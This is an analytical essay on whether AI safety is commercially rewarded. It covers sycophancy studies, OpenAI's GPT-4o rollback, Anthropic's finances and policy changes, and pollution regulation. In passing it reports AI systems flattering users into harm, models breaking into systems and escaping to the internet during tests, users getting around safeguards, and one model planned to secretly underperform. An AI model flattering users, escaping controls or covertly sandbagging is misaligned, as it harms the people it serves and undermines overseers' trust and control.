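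The survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, which assumes something researchers ought to measure. *SAVeR²* (2026) has a better definition, under which the tax is any drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends testing safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must suffer. The evidence supports this approach, since the tax is real in some models and close to zero in others, and a single figure for it would be misleading.

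*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports one of the less demanding methods, which adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from and has only a marginal effect on its general abilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to add and barely reduces performance. If that's right, most techniques in use will be of this kind, and someone who looks only at what companies already do will underestimate the effort and performance loss that other safety techniques would involve.

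### When people like the worse advice better

Training a model on human ratings is good for business because it produces answers people like. But people also like hearing that they are right. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. A later version in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405. The researchers first measured how sycophantic 11 leading models were, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post selected, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

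In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four such disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got the approving chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The harmful effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where feeling right rose by up to 62% and willingness to make amends fell by up to 28%.

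The researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compares approval with condemnation, and it's hardly surprising that people prefer approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval anyway.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user's views. Participants then chose which they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging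 chatbot tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

In another of their studies, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted, and they valued emotional support and validation far more from people close to them than from an AI system. The sycophantic chatbot won the later contest largely by offering support that people had said they would rather get from friends. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social contact, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who talked to the neutral chatbot.

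A smaller experiment found the same split between what people like and what helps them. Hall and Hart (2026), as described by the Korean site Prism Agenda, had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those who talked to an agreeable chatbot enjoyed it more and wanted to use it again, but those who talked to a challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful replies. A popular chatbot on its default settings had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

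### Evidence that users don't want ever more flattery

The largest of these experiments had more reassuring results. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and deciding how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to none.

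The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's first leaning than against it, but talking to it moved people away from that leaning on average. Their answers also became slightly more accurate in tasks that had a right answer. This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions things the user hadn't thought of. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further toward their first leaning.

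People also liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The researchers gave some of them the chatbot they asked for, so that choice had consequences. Participants cared more about quality than about sycophancy, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

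These findings are compatible with the others. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with a very sycophantic one. They also tested 54 other models from eight companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's view than against it. They suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, competition would stop developers from flattering users more and more, but it would also discourage them from flattering users less, even where the usual amount does harm. Flattery about a quarrel with a friend is probably more dangerous than flattery about a share forecast, so the harm that Cheng and colleagues found may well be real in its own setting.

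### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It trained the updated model partly by rewarding answers that had earned a thumbs-up from users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations generally looked good, as did A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version while others keep the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, and it released the update because users had liked it.

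OpenAI finished releasing the new model on April 25. Within two days, users were mocking it for praising absurd ideas, and on April 28 OpenAI began to restore an earlier version. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test had preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the launch. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing.

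Market pressure fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of users' complaints, but the version it restored, from late March, was also too sycophantic, as Sam Altman admitted. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. Users had complained about ridiculous flattery, while a milder form, which people may not notice or may even enjoy, remained the default for hundreds of millions of them.

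Hill and Valentino-DeVries found almost 50 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine needed hospital treatment. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but some users called it colder and felt they had lost a friend. According to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

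After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill even without ChatGPT. If all of them had left, OpenAI would have lost far fewer users than it hoped to gain by making the product more appealing. An A/B test that averages over all users will hardly show harm to such a small group.

Reducing sycophancy doesn't seem technically difficult. Prism Agenda reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree cut replies that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. For this kind of safety, the alignment tax may be mainly lost popularity. OpenAI argued that one default personality could not suit ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, and has since let customers choose their own. That gives people more control, but the users most at risk from flattery may be the ones who choose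 a flattering personality.

### What people would pay

People can give a chatbot a high rating without losing money, so economists prefer to ask for bids. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) explains a standard method. Participants receive some money and can bid to use an AI tool in a task that pays $0.50 if they succeed. A computer then draws a random price. Anyone who bid at least that much gets to use the tool and pays the drawn price rather than their own bid.

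The rule makes an honest bid the best one. Someone who expects to succeed half the time should bid $0.25. If she bids $0.40 and the price is $0.35, she pays too much, and if she bids $0.10 and the price is $0.15, she misses a bargain. If she later believes that the tool works 70% of the time, her best bid rises by ten cents. Bids can therefore show how much people would pay for reliability, but they reflect only how reliable people believe the tool is.

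In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for something close to a safety certificate, a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. On average, they bid close to the amount that was best for them on purely economic grounds. Those who chose the personalised AI service bid more than was best for them, although theory predicted that they would pay less than others.

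This supports the middle version of the win-win claim, because it suggests that buyers will pay for protection they can't check themselves if they trust the label. But the conditions were close to a best case. The label removed all risk of a leak, which no real certificate can do, and the paper warns that this may have raised the bids. Bidders were also paying to protect themselves, so the result shows little about what people would pay to protect strangers.

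Surveys of hypothetical payments are weaker evidence, but one suggests that people who trust AI more are more likely to pay for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents that do various tasks. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for help with physical health and $2 for emotional support. The odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee were 1.52 times as high for each additional unit of trust, so if half of one group would pay, about 60% of a group one unit more trusting would. Among those willing to pay, trust made no significant difference to the amount.

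If trust works like this in real markets, a developer that becomes more trusted will win more customers but may not be able to charge each of them more. Trust is also a poor measure of safety. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and often called it objective or fair. This is a severe form of the credence goods problem, because participants mistook the fault for a strength. A developer could therefore gain the same customers by flattering them.

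### What businesses say decides a purchase

Businesses have more money at stake than most users and can employ people to compare models. In January, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a survey of 100 senior managers at very large companies in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). It reports that these buyers attributed Anthropic's growth in software development and data analysis to rapid gains in capability. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in the survey were using its most advanced models, which cost more than its older ones.

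When an established supplier such as Microsoft offered a suitable product, 65% of the companies preferred to buy it, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. Over a third preferred closed models, whose developers don't publish the parameters, partly because they thought their data would be more secure. These preferences favour suppliers that a company already knows, which may not be the safest ones.

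Andreessen Horowitz had also surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025, and concluded that security and cost had "gained ground on overall accuracy and reliability", as quoted by Cottrill Research. The two surveys suggest that large companies care about some kinds of safety. Security can rule a supplier out, while capability seems to explain most of the switching between those that remain. A developer therefore has good reason to meet the safety requirements of large buyers such as banks, but less reason to exceed them.

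Neither survey is strong evidence. Andreessen Horowitz discloses that it is an investor in OpenAI, and the managers in its 2026 survey were not a random sample. Managers may also give respectable reasons for decisions they based on price. A stricter test would ask them to choose between a safer model and a more capable one at different prices.

Business buyers also make mistakes. In a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku, 74% said they regretted at least one major choice of AI supplier or platform from the previous 18 months. Dataiku sells a rival platform and benefits from such regrets. Still, if even half that many were dissatisfied, expert buyers would judge AI products less reliably than they must for the middle version of the claim to hold.

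### Which kinds of safety buyers want

Buyers notice common errors and want fewer of them. The experiments support the win-win claim best for safety work that reduces these errors, as shown by the preferences for InstructGPT and for newer models. Buyers also want data security, though it is harder to see, and will pay for it if somebody they trust vouches for it.

Users often can't perceive protection from harm to themselves and would rather not have it. They may even pay to avoid it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how Replika, an app for creating AI companions, began charging users for erotic messages. Some users became so dependent on their companions that they said they needed them to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI, whose model Replika had used, stopped working with the app and banned adult content in 2021. In October 2025, while trying to win users back, OpenAI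 announced that it would lift the ban for adults. Many adults want such conversations and come to no harm, and a company that refuses to offer them gives up paying customers.

None of these experiments gave participants a choice that would have protected someone else from fraud, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Wang and colleagues do not report preventing such misuse as a reason buyers gave for choosing a supplier, and the buyers who mentioned security meant the security of their own data. An honest customer would notice filters against misuse mainly when they block a legitimate request, and would then have a reason to prefer a model without them.

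## What AI companies' sales and decisions show

AI companies have had to decide whether to pay to protect strangers, sometimes with billions of dollars at stake, a choice no one in the experiments was asked to make. The companies' accounts and decisions show what they gave up and what happened next, but seldom why customers bought their products.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has long argued that safety helps sales, and its accounts have been public since October 2026. Its prospectus showed revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, fourteen times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an amended version, filed a week later, showed revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone.

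Anthropic told investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses, a cautious form of the middle version of the win-win claim. It also warned that delaying models could slow it down relative to rivals with fewer constraints. Together, these statements are much weaker than Jack Clark's 2024 bet that safer technology makes more money.

Anthropic also reminds investors on the cover that, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh their "pecuniary interests" against its mission. Investors therefore had reason to expect that some safety work might not be profitable.

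Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If he's right, that is mild evidence against the middle version, because a company that expected investors to reward expensive precautions would have drawn attention to them.

Investors have reasons to care about safety failures. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. But liability and regulation come from the law rather than from buyers.

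### Why growth doesn't show that safety sells

Anthropic has presented itself as the careful AI company since its founders left OpenAI. Its revenue grew fourteenfold in a year when that reputation hardly changed, so the reputation can't explain the growth by itself. The growth may still have depended on it. A bank, for example, might have waited until a supplier it trusted had a good enough model, and then bought a lot.

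Rijo reports from the filing that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Because those customers had already chosen Anthropic, with its safety record, the simplest explanation for the increase is that the models could do much more work for them, especially in software. Martin Cid Magazine attributes much of the growth to Claude's programming tools, and the managers in Andreessen Horowitz's survey also credited the models' capability.

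The third-quarter results support the same conclusion. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47%, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on several Claude models that people disliked, an impressive new model from OpenAI, and a rule about storing customers' data that Anthropic had introduced for safety. He doesn't suggest that customers had started to see Anthropic as careless.

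To show that safety causes sales, researchers would need cases in which safety changed while capability and price stayed the same. One possible case is Anthropic's disclosure on July 30, 2026, that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The disclosure did not change the models' capabilities. If businesses that let Claude act on their own systems then cut their spending on Claude more than businesses that only used it to draft text, the difference would be a rough measure of what safety is worth to them.

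An experiment would be better still. Anthropic could offer 2,000 similar businesses the same model at the same price and show half of them an independent safety rating. If 30% of the businesses that saw a good rating bought the model, and 25% of the others did, the rating would have raised sales by a fifth. Records of lost contracts would also help, if salespeople noted which rival won and why. AI companies hold most of this data.

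### What a delay costs

Anthropic disclosed that more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. That is at least $13.6 billion, or nearly $150 million a day, which explains why AI companies worry about delays. But a delay would not lose all of that revenue. If Anthropic had released a new model six weeks late, most customers would have kept paying for the old one.

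Two simple assumptions give a better idea of the loss. One is that the exposed revenue would have been a tenth lower while customers waited. The other is that the delay would have set back all of Anthropic's growth. Revenue grew 47% in a quarter, or about 3% a week, so a six-week setback would have left it 16% lower.

| Delay | Revenue exposed | Lost if customers spend a tenth less on it | Lost in one quarter if all growth comes that much later |
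| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | $2.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 42 days | $6.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 90 days | $13.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $5.3 billion |

The last column is probably too high for a short delay, because some growth comes from customers finding new uses for models they already have. But neither estimate includes the loss of customers who move to a rival and never return, which AI companies seem to fear most.

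Lost profit would be smaller than lost revenue, since Anthropic would need less computing power. In the third quarter it rented $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long contracts. But this saving will shrink, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and will owe much of that whether or not a new model is ready.

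A delay can still be good business for a company with so much to lose. When Anthropic filed to go public, InterCapital put its value at $965 billion. A six-week delay that cost $2.7 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of an accident that destroyed the company by about 0.3 percentage points. In Dean Ball's example of an attack that does $5 trillion of damage, the same delay would be worth its cost to society if it lowered the probability by only 0.05 points. If the reduction fell between those two figures, a company interested only in profit would refuse a delay that everyone else would want.

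More such choices are coming. In the amended filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. Mowshowitz took the original filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He was at least partly wrong, because a month later Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

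### The promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed the promise on February 24, 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but nonbinding.

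The promise required little of Anthropic in 2023, when its models were nowhere near the thresholds. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's history with the company's value, which was $4 billion when the promise existed in its early form and $380 billion when Anthropic dropped it. The writer does not claim that one caused the other. But as models approached the thresholds, a pause became both more likely and more expensive, so one would expect a company to look for a way out at about this point.

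Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a different reason. He said it no longer made sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping wouldn't help anyone. Dario Amodei had also said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, 2026).

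Kaplan's argument is reasonable, because a pause by one company protects the public only if its rivals don't build the same thing a few months later. But the argument also implies that Anthropic didn't expect the market to reward a company for taking the most expensive precaution in the policy.

Dropping the promise doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's business. The company's value rose from $380 billion to $965 billion within months, though its sales would explain that regardless of what investors thought of the policy. Earlier changes to the policy hadn't hurt the business either, even though SaferAI, which grades how AI developers manage risk, had lowered Anthropic's score. It cut the score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, because the company had replaced numerical limits with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later.

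Most customers have probably never read the policy, and they won't switch to a competitor over a broken promise they didn't know about. The summary *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes an accusation that Anthropic had already dropped several other commitments without saying so openly.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

In the same month, Anthropic kept a different restriction. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

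Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million. The label was more dangerous, because companies that sell to the military might also drop Claude. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and said that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

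In August, a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld another version, made under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic did gain some consumers. At the end of February, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, just after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Many people said they were switching in protest, although OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits. But a few weeks earlier, Anthropic had also run a Super Bowl commercial attacking advertising in ChatGPT, so not every new user came because of the dispute. Downloads of a free app also don't show how many people stayed or paid.

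This case is nearly the opposite of the bank's wish for fewer invented figures, because the restriction protects people the government might watch or attack, and the government, as the customer, saw it as a defect. Theory predicts that a company will lose sales by protecting outsiders from its own customers, and Anthropic lost these sales. Its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so it could clearly afford the loss, but nobody knows how much it would have earned without the dispute.

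The case is also good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for what it believes in, because it knew the customer might leave and could not have known that consumers would approve.

### Fable and its customers' data

Anthropic had another expensive summer after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June, together with Mythos 5, a version for approved organizations. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson (2026) describes how users soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government responded with an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model. To comply, Anthropic had to turn both models off for everyone.

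A company that loses its best product within days of launch has a strong reason to improve its safeguards. But the pressure came from the government, not from buyers, and it may have been disproportionate. Anthropic said the demonstration it saw had uncovered only a few minor, known weaknesses. Other companies' public models stayed on sale, although Anthropic said they could find the same weaknesses.

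The longer dispute was about data retention. Many large companies had contracts under which Anthropic deleted their prompts and Claude's answers immediately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that from June 9 the company would keep both for 30 days whenever anyone used its most capable models.

Anthropic wanted to compare requests over time to catch misuse. A criminal can split an attack into harmless-looking requests and spread them over many sessions and accounts. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record of it will miss the pattern. Comparing requests mostly protects the targets of attacks, but it can also help a customer whose passwords have been stolen.

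Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier keep confidential records. According to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026), many of them could not adopt Anthropic's new models, and Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of them. In August, OpenAI began testing a rival safety system with early customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the system sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without revealing what the customer wrote.

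Two weeks later, Anthropic gave way. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new design that it worked on with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons, and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system. By November 23, business customers could keep their prompts and answers on their own servers, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

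In some ways this is one of the better examples of competition improving safety. Anthropic had treated privacy and monitoring as a trade-off, but under pressure from customers and a rival it found a way to offer much of both. A safeguard that lets banks use the model also protects more people than one that stops them from using it, at least if the banks would otherwise have bought a model with weaker monitoring.

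But customers were pressing for their own privacy, and Anthropic had to fit its protections for other people around that demand. Until the new system was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention, although it still maintained that effective detection requires stored data. The finished design also has a gap, because warnings about misuse by a customer's own management go to the people responsible. This may not matter much for large banks, which are unlikely to build biological weapons, but it would matter if Anthropic offered the same terms to companies it knew less well.

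There is no public figure for how many sales Anthropic lost because of the 30-day rule. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule change, together with lower prices, the big win for customers in the September launch. That suggests the lost sales were large enough for Anthropic to notice.

### Safety as a licence

Thompson has a less flattering explanation of why safety and profit go together at Anthropic. He thinks a company convinced of its own responsibility can pursue its commercial interests more aggressively than its rivals, because its staff see each move as a safety measure.

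Thompson argues that developers spend billions on a model, and that competitors soon copy much of what it can do and sell it cheaply. To escape this, a developer needs a direct relationship with users, so that it learns from their work and they find it hard to leave. Rules that let the developer keep customers' data and that restrict what other companies can do with its model serve that purpose. Thompson expects Anthropic to restrict access further and to give safety as the reason.

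His best example is a restriction on people who build AI. When Anthropic launched Fable, it said it would secretly make the model worse at helping to develop advanced language models. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of use. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but the rule also handicapped its competitors. After complaints, Anthropic switched to openly sending such requests to an older model.

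In an earlier article, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), Thompson wrote that he saw "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision" where Anthropic's supporters saw a regrettable safety measure. He thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere, which he respects but also fears, because sincere people can justify almost anything to themselves. He also thinks their sincerity is why safety and business fit together so well at Anthropic. Researchers who might dislike working for an ordinary monopolist are glad to join a company that protects humanity, while OpenAI lost many of its best people in fights over its purpose.

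If he's right, some of the apparent evidence for the win-win claim doesn't support it. When a bank pays extra for a reliable model, the developer gains because a buyer values safety. A developer that keeps rivals away from its best model also gains, but from having fewer competitors, and it would gain just as much if the danger were imaginary.

The theory explains Anthropic's secret restriction well, but not its refusal to the Pentagon, except perhaps through staff loyalty. The refusal lost Anthropic a customer and led to months of trouble with the government. Thompson could also imagine Anthropic one day training on the data it retained and citing safety as the reason. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission, and within three months it had agreed to let those customers store the data themselves.

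When a safety measure also helps the company, outsiders can ask whether a cheaper or less self-serving measure would have protected people equally well. For example, openly sending developers to an older model slows them down about as much as secretly misleading them, and it doesn't make other customers wonder what else the company is hiding.

### Smaller sacrifices

The Chinese company Moonshot has provided an unusually clear measurement of an alignment tax. When it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which means it failed twice as often.

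Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. It couldn't supervise people who downloaded them, so it had to make the model safer before releasing them.

The commercial harm seems to have been small. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in early December, K3.1 Pro led the models with public weights on an index compiled by the tester Artificial Analysis. Most customers want a model that writes software or answers questions, and few care about attack skills, apart from security firms that test their clients' defences.

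The safety gain may have been small too. Moonshot gave up some hacking ability, but its previous model scored 33% on the same test, so the new one kept more than four fifths of the improvement and is still far better at hacking. People who download it can also try to train the missing skills back in.

OpenAI sacrificed development time in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI used the pause to change its procedures so that it now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and can halt a model's output through a central system within 35 seconds of an order.

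Rivals kept working during the pause, and OpenAI has said it put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Any lasting damage is hard to see, since Artificial Analysis ranked an OpenAI model second in its main index in November. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had already hacked Hugging Face in July, and a second escape could have brought lawsuits or a government order like the one that took Fable offline. An eleven-day pause after a frightening incident is about what one would expect from a company that sensibly protects its own interests, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for a year.

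### When an unsafe product sells

If the market reliably punished carelessness, Elon Musk's AI company xAI should have suffered in January 2026. Users of the social network X had found in the previous weeks that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to make people appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including thousands that appeared to show children.

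The people who made the images were users, and hardly any of the victims were paying customers. xAI first responded by restricting image generation on X to paying subscribers, which for a few days made the harmful feature a reason to subscribe. It blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes only after more public anger. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

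Investors hardly seemed to mind the scandal. In the middle of it, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than it had sought. In February, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, and in June SpaceX raised $75 billion in a public share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Investors had probably agreed to most of the $20 billion before the scandal began. Musk controlled both sides of the merger, so the market didn't set its price, and people who bought SpaceX shares were also investing in its rocket and satellite businesses. Some businesses may have decided against Grok without saying so publicly.

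Even so, the visible penalties came from governments. The EU later banned apps that make such images, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. It covers every company in the market, including those whose products never made such images.

### Models that may be too dangerous to sell

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

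Staff had already begun to object in public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Departures like Coxon's give Anthropic slightly more reason to be careful, because it depends on people who share these concerns, though Hubinger shares them and stayed.

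Holding models back for long would be extremely expensive. Raschka calculated that the best model with public weights was only about three months behind the best ones that companies sell. If Anthropic stopped releasing new models, customers could therefore download one as good as its best by about March. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from being ahead, so it would lose much more than it would from a six-week delay, and no plausible gain in reputation would make up for the loss.

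But a company that keeps a model from customers can still use it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI build better AI. A model too dangerous to sell could be the most valuable one for that purpose. Keeping it internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but does much less to prevent loss of control, since the model still works on the company's own systems. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

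This can tempt a company to withhold a model from release and take credit for caution while continuing the work that its own staff find most frightening.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center complained that Anthropic warns people about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

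The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement's signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. By November 24, the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Anthropic has long answered this kind of criticism by saying that others will build the technology anyway, so it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. Twelve days after the statement, it announced its six-week delay and asked for laws that would slow everyone down. That partly answers the charge of racing. But Anthropic usually compares itself with its rivals, and it could be the safest of the leading companies and still not be safe, which is the standard used in the statement.

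Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had expected. On November 17, the company expected a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the final offer price, which means the offer price was about $83. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

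Investors may have bought shares without judging Anthropic safe. The statement contained little they didn't already know, and Anthropic had warned them of catastrophe in its prospectus. They may have thought the critics were wrong, or they may have agreed and bought anyway, because a share price reflects harm to third parties only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it.

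## What studies of regulation show

Governments can make companies take precautions they wouldn't choose themselves. Some advocates promise that such rules cost business nothing on net, which is one of the two forms of the strong win-win claim. Few AI safety rules are old enough to test that promise, but economists have spent thirty years testing it on pollution rules, and some have since studied data protection rules.

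### Why a rule might pay for itself

Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that well-designed pollution rules can prompt innovations that partly, or even more than fully, offset the cost of complying. This claim, known as the Porter hypothesis, contradicted the assumption of nearly all economists in the early 1990s that such rules protected the public at companies' expense.

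One argument that regulation can benefit companies is that pollution is often waste. A company has paid for every chemical that leaves its factory through a drain. Managers have limited attention and may never have measured the loss. A rule makes them look for it and stops rivals from gaining an edge by delaying investment in cutting pollution.

Porter and van der Linde thought that strict rules could even be cheaper than lax ones. Suppose a lax rule leads a factory to fit a $1 million filter, which does nothing else for the business. A strict rule forces it to spend $3 million on a new process that saves $3.5 million in materials. The factory gains $0.5 million under the strict rule and loses $1 million under the lax one.

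Some companies have saved money by changing their processes in response to regulation. When regulators made Dow Chemical close some wastewater ponds, it spent $250,000 on a new process that saved $2.4 million a year. The Robbins Company, a jewelry maker facing closure for breaking its discharge permits, spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its water. The system saved over $115,000 a year and improved the company's plating.

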